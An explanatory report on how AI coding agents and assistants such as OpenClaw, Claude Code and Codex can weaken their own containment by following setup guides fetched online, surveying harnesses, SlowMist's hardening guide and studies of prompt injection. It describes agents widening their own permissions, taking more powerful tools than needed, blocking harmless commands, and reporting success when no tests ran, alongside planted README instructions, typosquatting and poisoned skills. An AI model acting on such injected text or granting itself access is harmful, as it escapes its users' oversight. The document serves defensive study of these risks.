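# Risks when AI agents configure their own security from instructions fetched online

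## What does it mean for an AI agent to configure its own security?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a file editor. Programmers use agents to write and test code, install packages, set up servers and edit configuration files. Some configuration files on a developer's computer control which folders the agent can write to, which websites it can contact and which of its actions need a person's approval. An agent configures its own security when it changes those files. The instructions it follows may come from a web page that neither its maker nor its user wrote. Some guides, including one from the security firm SlowMist, are written for the agent itself to read.

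### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user's request becomes part of the prompt, a longer text that also contains standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, software outside the model runs the command and adds the output to the prompt. The model then reads the entire updated prompt and again either answers or requests a tool. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

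*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes a round in symbols. Given the text so far, *ctx*, the model proposes a pair (*t*, *a*), where *t* is a tool and *a* is its arguments. The surrounding software runs the tool and obtains an observation *o*, and the next round starts from *ctx* · *o*, the old text with *o* appended. Whether *o* is a list of file names or a stranger's web page, it becomes part of the single text from which the model works out its next action.

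The software surrounding the model is called the harness. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* defines it as the scaffold that manages context, tool use, prompts, state and control flow. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a product in which Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness. The distinction matters for security because a model by itself only produces text. The harness acts on that text to change files and install packages, so it is the natural place for a check that does not rely on the model's judgement. Anthropic writes that instructions in a prompt or a standing file shape what Claude attempts, "but they don't change what Claude Code allows."

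That holds only as long as the harness's own rules don't change. But those rules are stored as text in files, which the model may be able to change with its file editor.

### The parts of containment

Containment is everything that limits what an agent can reach or do. Products differ in which parts of it they turn on by default. Anthropic documents the defaults for Claude Code, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes those for Codex. The defaults below were current in 2026, but they change often.

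| Part | What it limits | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) | What a running command can touch | Off until someone turns it on | On for local use |
| File permissions | Which folders commands can read and write | In the sandbox, writes go to the working folder and a temporary one; reads reach nearly the whole computer | Writes go to the working folder |
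| Network rules | Which sites commands can contact | In the sandbox, the list of allowed sites starts empty | No network access |
| Approvals | Which actions wait for a yes | A second model reviews most actions in interactive sessions | The user decides when the agent wants to leave the sandbox |
| Credentials | Which passwords and keys commands can see | No built-in block list; the user names what to hide | The cloud version removes secrets before the agent starts work |
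| Allowed tools | What the model can call at all | A rule can take a tool out of the model's view | Tools that advertise a destructive effect always need approval |

These parts overlap less than their names suggest. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, while its built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. Assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads is "the most common mistake", according to the University of Vermont's guide for its staff and students. Codex has a similar gap, as Bolin notes: its sandbox applies to the shell tool that Codex provides, but tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. So someone who follows a setup guide that turns on only one part may have much less protection than the word "sandbox" implies.

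The settings for all this mostly live in ordinary text files. Anthropic lists four for Claude Code:

- a user file in the home folder, which applies to every project on the machine;
- a shared file in the project folder, which a team passes around through version control, so that anyone who can commit to the project can write to it;
- a personal file in the same project folder;
- a managed file from the organisation's administrator, which overrides the others.

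The harness writes to these files too. When a user approves a command and chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves a new rule in the personal project file. Codex has a similar setup, with a user file in the home folder and separate project files. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* explains that the project files load only if the user trusts the project. Administrators can set additional requirements. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own network policy, which lets Codex reach expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for any unfamiliar domain.

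The agent itself may also be able to change these settings. It runs under the user's account and can run any command the user could, so it can edit any file the user can unless it is blocked. Both harnesses protect some settings files from the agent's own commands. Claude Code applies most settings changes without a restart, so an agent that loosens a permission may be working under the looser rule moments later.

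### How an online document reaches an agent

A setup document is any text that explains how to install or configure something. The most common kind is the README, the introductory file that accompanies a software project. Setup documents reach an agent by three routes, and how much of the text the user sees depends on the route.

Sometimes the user gives the agent a link to a guide and asks it to set up a program as the guide describes. The user has vouched for the link but probably hasn't read the whole guide. Bouras and colleagues treat the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings as trusted, and anything from the project folder or a command's output as untrusted. A linked guide fits this scheme awkwardly because the user, whose request is trusted, is asking the agent to follow untrusted text.

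The agent often finds the document by itself. For example, when an installation fails, the agent may search for the error message and read several pages that the user never sees. These may include a README or an llms.txt file, which some websites publish to guide language models through their content. By default, Codex answers searches from a stored index that OpenAI maintains, which reduces exposure to recently altered pages, but OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

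The harness can also load a document without anyone asking. An instruction file is a text file of standing guidance for agents. The best-known format, AGENTS.md, is used by more than 60,000 open-source projects, and a typical file lists setup commands, tests and style rules. Agents automatically read the nearest such file in the folder tree and try to run the tests it lists. Skills, which are shareable packages of instructions and sometimes scripts, load in a similar way. Claude Code shows the model a short description of each skill at the start of a session and loads the full text when the model uses it. These files are on the user's disk by the time the agent reads them, but many came from the internet as part of a downloaded project. Bouras and colleagues class them as untrusted because any contributor to the project can change them.

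An instruction file has influence, then, without having authority over the harness. Anthropic describes Claude Code's own version as "context, not enforced configuration".

### Text to read and text to obey

Confusion between commands and content also affected older computer systems, and engineers fixed some of it. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, gives the example of the telephone network, which once carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a person who whistled the right tone could operate the switches. A redesign that was standard by the 1980s prevented this by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

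Databases had a similar problem. A visitor could type a database command into a web form and the database would run it, until programmers began passing the visitor's text in a way that the database can never interpret as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this fix can't be applied to language models. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the tokens so far, and it has no separate mechanism for instructions.

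Harnesses do label the text they give a model. Codex marks each item in the prompt with a role, and Bolin gives the order of priority as system, developer, user, assistant. Agents also have a role for tool output, which includes fetched web pages. Developers train models to give higher roles more weight, which helps, but the model has to infer the role from the text and can get it wrong. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) finds that such mistakes predict whether an attack succeeds. It also cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues and by Zhan and colleagues, in which human testers and attacks that adapt to the defence succeeded close to 100% of the time against models with near-perfect scores on standard injection tests. High benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that a boundary exists.

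A model turns every token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and places instructions and data in the same numerical space. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of attacks is impossible in such a model if nothing outside the shared space enforces a separation. The proof rules out a guarantee from the model alone, but it does not establish how rare successful attacks could become, and it leaves room for designs that add the separation. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists candidates, including marking blocks of text as non-executable and using external policy engines to decide which content may authorise an action. The survey treats today's delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful, but not as a hard security boundary.

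Indirect prompt injection attacks exploit all this. Someone places instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them although its user never gave them. In David C's example, a job applicant gets an interview by hiding an instruction to the recruiter's language model in a CV, without ever accessing the recruiter's system.

Agents have to obey some of what they read. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that an agent must let a tool's documentation change its behaviour, or it could not learn to use the tool. Setup guides are an extreme case, because the user wants the agent to obey them. The paper distinguishes a harmful injection from a welcome adjustment by the provenance of the text that prompted the change and by the scope of the change.

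Provenance means where a document or package came from, who published it and whether anyone has altered it since. Identical copies of a printer manual on the manufacturer's website and a hobbyist's forum can still differ in provenance, because different people can edit them. Web browsers have for years had tools to identify the address a script came from and check that the script is the one the site's developer approved. Christodorescu and colleagues find that agents mostly lack equivalent tools, and that the source of an instruction is hard to establish once the instruction is in the prompt.

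Typosquatting is a way of faking provenance by registering a package or web domain under a name that people easily mistake for a genuine one. For example, an unrelated publisher might release a package with the same name as a popular calendar package, but with one letter doubled. A person who makes that typo installs the wrong package, and so does an agent that copies the misspelling from a guide.

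### One task or every later task

The harm a bad document does depends heavily on how long its effects last. Each Claude Code session begins without the previous conversation, so a misleading page that the agent read on Monday is no longer in the model's context on Tuesday. The page may have ruined Monday's work by recommending an obsolete version or, much worse, by leading the agent to delete files or send a password to a stranger, and some of that damage can't be repaired. But the next task still starts under the same limits as before.

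A changed security setting stays on disk and can affect later tasks. Suppose a guide to a charting program includes a step that allows network access to every site because the installer needs to download fonts. The agent makes the change, and the charts appear. A week later, the user asks the same agent to sort some email, and one message contains a prompt injection with instructions to send the mailbox elsewhere. The rule that would have blocked this no longer exists. This can happen even if the guide was written in good faith, and nothing in the email task shows that the guide led to the change.

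The effect of a change to an agent's security settings depends on which file is edited. An edit to the user file in the home folder affects every project on the machine, while an edit to the shared project file can affect each teammate who downloads the project. Claude Code also keeps notes for itself and loads up to the first 200 lines of them at the start of each session. A bad instruction in those notes would keep influencing the model, though the harness would not enforce it as it does rules.

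Harness designers can make a permission expire when it is no longer needed. When the sandbox is on and the reviewing model handles approvals, Claude Code can allow access to a website for a single command and revoke it when the command ends. By contrast, answering "don't ask again" for a shell command creates a rule for all future sessions in that project. The most worrying changes are those that make further changes easier. Anthropic warns that if users turn off the sandbox's file isolation while commands run without prompts, a command could rewrite startup files or the settings file itself, and so "widen its own access on the next run".

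## Why are security guides now written for agents to carry out?

Traditional security guides are written for a person who will read them and type the commands. In early 2026 the security firm SlowMist published one for an AI agent to carry out. The user drops the file into a chat, and the agent changes its own settings. The guide, *openclaw-security-practice-guide* (2026), is hosted on GitHub and covers OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on the user's own device and takes requests through messaging apps. Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. By late August 2026 it had about 388,000 stars on GitHub and was the fastest-growing project in the site's history, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*.

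### SlowMist's guide for OpenClaw

The user sends OpenClaw the guide, asks it to look for risks and for conflicts with the current setup, and then tells it to deploy. OpenClaw adopts a list of "red lines" (actions that must wait for a person's approval) and a procedure for inspecting new skills. It also tightens file permissions and schedules a nightly audit. The audit reports on 13 measures, including those that show no problems, and can include a backup of the agent's files. Afterwards, the user can run a mock attack to test whether the agent stops where it should.

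SlowMist also publishes an audit script, but only for people to read. The firm expects the agent to extract the logic from the guide and deploy it. So a user who reviews the published script may not have reviewed the one that runs every night.

SlowMist calls this an experiment in implanting a "Mental Seal" in an AI, and acknowledges that the red lines work only if the model can tell which commands cross them. A weak model may block harmless commands or allow dangerous ones, and it may read the list so literally that it misses a different command with the same effect. SlowMist recommends a strong, recent reasoning model and warns that a poor one can have "consequences worse than having no security policy at all." For small models, it suggests using only the file locks and having a person inspect skills.

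The locks can also cause problems, because no program can change a locked file until someone removes the lock. If the model locks the wrong file, OpenClaw may stop working. If that file is critical to the operating system, the user may have to start the machine in recovery mode to fix it. Even a correct lock on OpenClaw's main settings file makes upgrades fail until someone removes it.

SlowMist also treats the guide as a possible target. Once its text is in the agent's prompt, a malicious skill could tamper with it, and the agent would then follow altered red lines. The nightly audit script runs as root, the Linux account with full rights over the machine, so anyone who alters the script gains a back door that runs every night. SlowMist therefore recommends locking the script too. The lock helps against accidents and programs with fewer rights, but the guide assumes that OpenClaw itself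 runs as root, and root can remove the lock.

This assumption is unusual. Official Chinese guidance, which CGTN (2026) reported in March, advises ordinary users to install OpenClaw on a dedicated device, a virtual machine or a container, and not to give it administrator rights. SlowMist wrote its guide for people who want the most capable agent possible on a personal Linux server. Someone can follow that guide fully and still run the agent with rights that the official guidance advises against.

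SlowMist also warns that further OpenClaw updates may make some of the guide's measures ineffective or incompatible. It tested version 2.7 of the guide on OpenClaw releases up to 2026.3 and wrote version 2.8, still a beta, for 2026.4 and later. Copies of the guide add to the uncertainty. *OpenClaw Security Guide*, by huamu668, repackages the text as a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill marketplace. According to the skill's ClawHub page, it is a plausible playbook but should not be applied word for word without human review, and users should confirm that the text really came from SlowMist and keep folders of credentials out of the automatic backup.

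### Other guides and rule sets

Knownsec, another security firm, divides the work differently in *openclaw-security*. The user pastes a guide into the OpenClaw chat so that the agent will follow it in later conversations. But the user, not the agent, runs the audit script and types the commands that keep OpenClaw's control port off the public internet. Knownsec also says not to run the agent as root.

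*ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further than either firm by having the agent install its own supervisor. OpenClaw follows instructions in a short text file to download the Watcher, a second agent that monitors the first and can pause it to ask the user for confirmation. Once installed, the Watcher runs as a separate process, and the first agent can't uninstall it even if instructed to. However, this still depends on the first agent installing the Watcher correctly.

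Programmers have similar documents for coding agents, although these mostly cover the code an agent writes rather than how to contain the agent. In August 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published sample text for an assistant's instruction file. OpenSSF (2025) advises developers to keep the instructions concise and take only the parts that apply to their project, because irrelevant rules can lead the assistant to write unnecessary or even incorrect code.

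Cisco's Project CodeGuard is a larger set of rules and skills. According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Cisco's Donation of Project CodeGuard to CoSAI*, Cisco released it as open source in October 2025 and donated it to the industry coalition the following February. A developer can copy the rule files into a project folder, or a server can offer the rules as tools. With a server, the agent requests the relevant rule when it does something like handle passwords or build a database query.

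### The case for letting the agent do it

Most people don't configure security by hand. Linux has long had fine-grained ways to restrict programs, but *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) describes the policies most distributions ship as either too permissive or too complex to adapt, and notes that operators often disable or bypass them. Written security rules for agents are uncommon too. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, cites a study of 2,303 agent instruction files in which only 14.8% had any security content.

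One vendor's data suggests that permission prompts alone rarely restrain an agent. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites the vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests were probably fine, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless.

The problem is worse for people with no technical background. In *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) argue that these users are a large and growing part of OpenClaw's audience and that most security research is inaccessible to them. They wrote seven plain-language steps, such as using a standard account and prepaying for model use, and a companion skill that automates the main settings. Even a partly successful automatic setup could be an improvement for a user who would otherwise change nothing.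 Zheng and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether their skill works.

An agent can also fit a checklist to a particular machine. A security policy for one server rarely works on another because the programs and risks differ. *Rising From the Ashes* proposes that agents could observe the programs on each system and write a policy for it on demand. SlowMist relies on the same ability when it tells Mac and Windows users to have their agent adapt the Linux guide.

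There is decent evidence that agents can harden ordinary computers. *SHIELDS* (2026) describes a team of agents that fixed security problems on Linux virtual machines. A scanner compared each machine with the US Defense Information Systems Agency's security checklist, the agents proposed and applied fixes, and the scanner's results guided the next attempt. Across six models, the system fixed up to 73% of the problems the scanner found, and a model's skill at gathering information and using tools mattered more than its size. But these agents were securing a separate machine and had an outside scanner to check their work, whereas an agent that follows SlowMist's guide is restricting itself.

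### The case against

The main objection is that the agent itself interprets the rules meant to restrict it. Liu and colleagues, whose own product includes text rules, rank such rules as the least safe of the three kinds of protection they compare, because the rules work only if they are well written and the model consistently obeys them. A user or an attacker could also tell the agent to remove the rules.

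A guide like SlowMist's mixes settings that the operating system enforces with instructions that depend on the model to follow them, and the user may not know which is which. Yan measured how often security rules in CLAUDE.md, the instruction file for Claude Code, have a built-in control to enforce them. In 481 public files, a search for words such as "must" and "never" found 4,661 candidate passages, of which a language model classed 870 as security rules. Only about 4–16% of those rules had a matching control, depending on how strict a match Yan required. For example, Claude Code can block a particular command, but it has no built-in way to enforce "never commit secrets" because its controls can't inspect the content of a commit. Both rules look alike in the file, and the developer gets no feedback about which one Claude Code will enforce. A manual check found that the word search caught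 about two thirds of the security rules, so the percentages apply only to rules with that kind of wording.

Agents also aren't especially careful to limit their privileges when they have a choice. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. This suggests that an agent might keep too much access if it decides how much to keep.

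SlowMist's preliminary review has a related weakness. The user asks the agent to find risks in the guide before deploying it, but the agent has to read the guide to do so. If someone has altered the file, the altered text is therefore already in the prompt from which the model produces its verdict. A strong model may well catch the alteration, but the user has no independent way to check that it did.

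Setup can be just as convenient without having an agent carry out a security guide. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a modified harness that a security team can distribute with a single install command. It scans skills, runs the agent in a sandbox and restricts its tools, and in tests it matched the best securely configured commercial agent. The user does as little work as with SlowMist's guide, but software applies the limits instead of relying on the model to interpret a guide. Cisco's *So you installed OpenClaw* promotes a similar approach with DefenseClaw, which checks skills and tool calls from outside the model.

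### What tests have found

Security rules seem to change the code that agents write. *Can Security Rules Make AI Generated Code Safer?* (Bartlett) describes Cisco's test of 22 CodeGuard rules on GPT-5. Two agents received the same 2,717 programming prompts. One could look up the rules and was told to check for relevant coding guidelines, while the other had neither the rules nor the instruction. Automatic scanners then counted possible security flaws in the code.

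| Set of prompts | Number of prompts | Flagged flaws without rules | Flagged flaws with rules | Code with no flags, without and with rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cisco's own templates | 680 | 107 | 65 | 88.8% and 92.2% |
| SecurityEval | 121 | 66 | 27 | 68.6% and 85.1% |
| CyberSecEval | 1,916 | 242 | 172 | 91.2% and 93.1% |

The total fell by 36%, from 415 to 264. Cisco wrote the first set of prompts to match its rules, so the two outside sets are better evidence, and the rules helped on both. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) reports a similar reduction across 400 web applications, where a fixed paragraph of security requirements cut reported findings by about a third with each of two coding tools. It also reports that when a user asks for security features, the tool chooses extra packages to provide them, and any weakness in those packages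 is not visible in the code the tool wrote.

Both experiments count scanner warnings, which aren't the same as real flaws. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested four coding agents with and without a 278-word rules file and read all 31 warnings from the study's checkers. Every warning was a false alarm. The agents had made none of the kinds of error Dhuri looked for, so the file had nothing to improve. Dhuri used small tasks and different checkers, so this doesn't overturn Cisco's result, but it is a reason to treat the 36% with some caution.

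Dhuri also found that a sensible rule can make an agent perform worse. One rule was to add idempotency keys, which let a server recognise a repeated request, but on these tasks it conflicted with another rule, to do exactly what the task specified. Three agents followed the task, and their scores barely changed. Codex added the keys, and its pass rate on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. It passed every test with a neutral file of the same length, so the rules caused the drop, not the extra text.

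The same study comes closest to a controlled test of whether written rules keep agents within limits, but its results are inconclusive. Dhuri put three of the agents in situations that might lead them to break a rule, such as one offering a destructive shortcut, with a filter that blocked forbidden requests. In 90 steps with the filter on, the agents tried to cross a limit five times, three times without the rules file and twice with it. These numbers are too small to show a difference. Also, because of an error in Dhuri's script, agents with the rules file never faced most of these situations with the filter off.

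Liu and colleagues tested SlowMist's guide as one of several rivals to ClawKeeper. They installed each product on a clean copy of OpenClaw with the GLM-5 model, and two people judged whether it stopped each attack without disrupting legitimate work. With 20 cases per category, SlowMist's guide stopped 45% of prompt injections, 70% of attempts to extract credentials and 60% of attempts to tamper with configuration files. ClawKeeper stopped 85–90% in the same categories, but its own developers designed the test. The study has no results for OpenClaw without protection, so it doesn't show how much the guide helped.

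No published study appears to have tested whether an agent that fetches a hardening guide ends up with the settings the guide describes, although the whole practice depends on this. Liu and colleagues measured attacks after installation, and *SHIELDS* measured work on other machines. SlowMist's version 2.8 procedure ends with the agent reporting on its own deployment.

There is some reason to expect mistakes. Before classifying the CLAUDE.md rules, Yan compiled a table of Claude Code's controls from the official documentation. A later check found that the table listed one setting as a limit on which folders the agent could use, when it grants access to more of them. The mistake didn't affect Yan's results, but an agent that made it while securing a computer would have widened its own access.

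## How can a fetched document weaken an agent's containment?

Text on a web page can change an agent's security settings only if the agent fetches the page, the model treats the text as guidance, the agent acts on it, and the action changes what the agent may do later. If any of these steps fails, the settings stay as they were, so a safeguard can go at each step.

### From page to setting

Suppose a user asks an agent to install a photo backup program, and the installation guide includes a step that lets the agent contact any website.

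The guide first has to enter the model's prompt. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from a US non-profit research organisation, includes a case in which an agent retrieves a harmful page on a user's behalf. Safeguards at this step limit which sites the agent can read, or filter out documents that come from untrusted sources or contain suspicious instructions before they reach the model. They offer little protection against the photo guide if it is on the program's official website, because the site is genuine and the user asked for the program.

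Next, the model has to treat the text as instructions, which depends partly on how the text arrives. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, explain that an instruction file reaches the model as an instruction, while anything the agent opens with a tool arrives as lower-ranked tool output. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one coding convention and the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. When the researchers added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, giving the existing code precedence, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

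A fetched guide has the lower rank of tool output, but it can still influence an agent a lot. Xu and Wu note that agents act on tool output when no instruction covers the matter, and a setup guide mostly covers matters the user hasn't mentioned, such as which websites a photo program needs. Developers can train models to be warier of fetched text, and users can add instructions to treat it as untrusted. Both measures make an agent less likely to follow a harmful guide, but neither guarantees that it won't. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* draws on six months of tests on a range of agents by the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The team found that prompt-based defences were "routinely subverted".

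The model can then act on its decision only if it has a suitable tool and permission to use it. Sandboxes, approvals and shorter lists of tools can limit what it does at this stage. MITRE recommends restricting tools once untrusted data has entered the prompt, and suggests always asking the user before high-consequence actions. NVIDIA advises allowing package installation only from validated repositories. An approval helps only if the person understands what the action will change, and a request for network access during an installation looks routine.

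Most actions, such as creating a folder for the photos, don't change what the agent is allowed to do later. The network step does if the agent can write to its own security settings. Vendors have fixed flaws that let agents alter their own settings. The safeguard is to prevent the agent from changing them. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* states, "The agent never grants itself access." This safeguard stops the network step whether the guide's writer was malicious or careless because, unlike a filter or a wary model, it doesn't require anyone to judge the document correctly.

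### Five states of a document

A fetched document may be written to do harm from the start, or it may be harmless when a user reviews it and change afterwards. MITRE describes publishers who release benign versions of a tool, collect downloads and good ratings, and then add something malicious in an update. The *Persistence (AML.TA0006)* part of OpenClaw's threat model treats harmful updates to skills as a separate threat from skills that are malicious when the user installs them. A careful review may catch a skill that is already malicious, but it doesn't protect against a later update unless the user also pins the reviewed version so that the software won't silently accept a new one.

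Only those two states require an attacker to write or alter the text. In the other three, the document is exactly what an honest author wrote.

A fetched document may point to a name that its owner has given up, such as a package name or web domain. Whoever takes over the name then controls what the agent downloads, without having to edit the document.

A fetched document may be wrong because its author made a mistake or because the software has changed since. Outdated instruction files are common. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which developers had never modified 73.8% of AI configuration files after first adding them. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) cites a check by Treude and Baltes that flagged possibly outdated references in the instruction files of 23.0% of 356 repositories.

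Mehtiyev and colleagues also tested how agents responded to three real outdated lines. They gave two models 22 bug-fixing tasks, with each line left outdated, corrected or removed, for a total of 732 runs. Agents ran the outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and followed the outdated procedure in about two thirds of runs. They never went to the outdated code location, because their tasks didn't require it. They still fixed the bug in nearly every run, because a missing folder soon becomes obvious and they searched for the right one. But in 19 of the 40 runs in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the outdated test command, its first check of the fix found no tests to run, and the computer still reported success.

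An outdated security setting would probably be harder to notice than an outdated folder path. A wrong path usually causes an error at some point, but a permission that is too broad doesn't make anything fail and may even make the installation go more smoothly.

Finally, a sound document may not suit the machine it is applied to. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* acknowledges that lists of allowed and forbidden actions that suit everyone are difficult to write, because people use agents for such different things. If someone applied SlowMist's guide, which was written for a personal Linux server, to a shared office computer, checking the guide's origin would not reveal a problem, because the document would be genuine and unaltered.

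### Four effects on containment

The most direct effect is wider permissions: the agent can reach more files or websites, or needs approval for fewer actions.

A guide can also lead the agent to install new software in its sandbox. The agent's permissions stay the same, but the software can usually do whatever the sandbox allows, which may include reading the user's project and contacting sites on the allowed list.

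Third, a fetched document can change where future downloads come from. Package managers, the programs that install and update software, keep a record of which registry to use. If the agent changes that record while following the document, later installations come from the new server, including ones the user requests for unrelated reasons.

Finally, a fetched document can add an instruction, such as a line in an instruction file or in the agent's own notes, that the model reads again in later sessions.

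An audit that checks only permissions would find the first of these changes and miss the rest. The table gives an everyday example for each document state.

| State of the document | Does an attacker touch the text? | Effect | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written to harm | Yes | New software inside the boundary | A guide to a free photo editor has the agent install a program that also copies the user's files |
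| Altered after review | Yes | Changed source for future downloads | A team approves a guide, and a month later someone edits it so that computers get their updates from a different server |
| Pointing to something abandoned | No | New software inside the boundary | A guide recommends a calendar add-on whose maker has given up the name, and the agent installs what a stranger now publishes under it |
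| Mistaken | No | Standing instructions that persist | The agent copies advice to use an old, insecure version of a program into its instruction file |
| Sound but unsuited | No | Wider permissions | A guide for an empty test computer allows access to every website, and the agent applies it to a laptop that holds tax records |

These pairings are only examples. A mistaken guide can also widen permissions, and a malicious one could have all four effects at once.

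### Why the change outlasts the task

MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, added to the ATLAS catalogue in September 2025, covers changes to an agent's configuration files. Such changes persist "beyond the life of a single agent" and affect every agent that shares the files. They include edits to the system prompt, the sources an agent consults, the settings of connected tools, and controls that require a person's approval. ATLAS rates the technique's maturity as "Demonstrated", and that of publishing poisoned tools for agents as "Realized".

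The entry, like the rest of the catalogue, is about adversaries, so it doesn't cover an honest author whose guide is out of date. An honest mistake spreads in the same way, because the harness loads a configuration file regardless of who changed it or why.

A fetched document's effects can spread through ordinary file reuse and sharing. *Memorix* (2026) points out that an agent leaves saved tool outputs and copies of files it has read in project folders or shared locations, where later sessions often read them again. Teammates who download the project inherit any altered settings without seeing the guide that prompted the change.

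According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the persistent changes a malicious skill makes outlast the skill in most cases, and a configuration change affects everything the agent does afterwards, including work that never involved the skill. The agent also cannot tell whether the user or a skill wrote an entry in an instruction file. It follows from Xu and Wu's account that a sentence gains authority when an agent copies it from a web page into such a file, because the model first receives it as tool output but later reads it as an instruction, with no sign of where it came from.

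*MemHarmBench* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents with long-term memory. An agent may save an outside instruction as a rule and apply it in a later session, after the original content is gone. The model may well ignore a bad rule at that point, but the harness applies a changed permission regardless of the model's judgment.

Agents also can't be relied on to fix outdated instructions. In the experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues, no agent repaired the outdated line in the instruction file, even after working around it, so the next session would have encountered the same line. The effect was small, about two extra tool calls per run for one model on one of the three lines. If the line were a security setting, each later session would run with the same security weakness.

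*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, examines how to repair what an agent has retained when it turns out to be "stale, poisoned, overscoped, or wrong". It proposes recording where each item came from, who or what may use it, and whether its consequences can be rolled back. Few ordinary settings files include this information. A line that allows access to every website looks the same whether the user chose it or an agent copied it from a guide.

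### Blocking writes to configuration files

NVIDIA's red team recommends blocking the last step, in which the agent changes its own configuration. Its January 2026 guidance lists three mandatory controls: the agent may connect only to known-good places on the network, may not write outside its working folder, and may not write to configuration files anywhere. The last rule covers instruction files such as CLAUDE.md as well as permission settings. It applies even inside the working folder, where the agent can otherwise write freely, partly because some configuration files name programs that the harness starts outside the sandbox. The user can't approve an exception from within the coding tool and has to edit the file by hand.

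NVIDIA repeated the point in July, advising that an agent's environment must not be able to configure itself. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* (2026), written for the college's development teams, is based on NVIDIA's January guidance.

The rule is stricter than common practice. Claude Code offers a "don't ask again" option, whereas NVIDIA says approvals should never persist, because one legitimate approval can make a later attack easier. The rule would also stop an agent from carrying out most of a guide like SlowMist's, so the user would have to make those changes by hand.

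In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested five operating-system controls for protecting an agent's memory file against six kinds of change. Two controls still allowed some kinds of change. The other three blocked all six, but also blocked an update that the operator had approved. The operating system could not distinguish the wanted update from the unwanted ones, because the same program was making the same kind of change to the same file. The researchers suggest a separate step for updates, such as a trusted program that makes the change on the agent's behalf.

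This is a weaker objection to NVIDIA's advice than it seems. Agents often need to update their memory, but they rarely have a good reason to change their own network rules mid-task. A complete block on changes disrupts little when it covers permissions, but it disrupts more when it covers instruction files and notes, which some agents revise as part of their normal work.

Monitoring is an alternative where blocking would be too disruptive. Elastic's detection rule *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* looks for unexpected programs changing the settings of AI tools. But Chen and colleagues found that legitimate changes are hard to distinguish from malicious ones through monitoring. A standard file-integrity checker flagged 52 of 55 attacks, but also all 32 ordinary runs in which the agent had legitimately changed its own files. The most selective detectors raised false alarms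 in only 3 of 60 ordinary runs, but they could assess only 23 of the 55 attacks.

Recovery worked better in the same tests. Backups that the agent couldn't reach restored the files after all eight attacks the researchers tried, but an attack could also destroy backups kept under the agent's own account. NVIDIA suggests discarding the sandbox after each task or rebuilding it on a schedule, which would also remove any software the agent had installed. However, strong isolation between sessions can remove long-term context that makes an agent useful (*Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, 2026).

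Restoring an earlier version also requires someone to know which version was good. If the original settings came from a mistaken guide, restoring them brings the mistake back, and blocking changes to them keeps it in place. NVIDIA acknowledges this limit of enforcement in general: "Policy can still be wrong". A user who copies a bad guide into the settings by hand gets the same weak containment as one whose agent copies it.

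## How often do agents follow harmful instructions in setup documents?

Published rates range from 0% to more than 85%. Much of that variation arises because researchers tested models of different ages, planted different instructions and counted different things as a successful attack. Three studies from 2026 tested setup documents directly. AI developers' own prompt injection tests cover newer models, but the results are for broader kinds of work, such as coding or browsing.

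### Planted instructions in real READMEs

The 85% figure comes from *You Told Me to Do It* by Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), who collected 500 READMEs from GitHub projects, divided evenly between Java, Python, C, C++ and JavaScript. One person added a harmful instruction to the setup steps in a copy of each README, and two others judged whether it looked plausible there. The resulting test set, ReadSecBench, simulates an attacker who has no access to the user's computer and can only publish or edit text, for example by contributing a change to a popular project's documentation.

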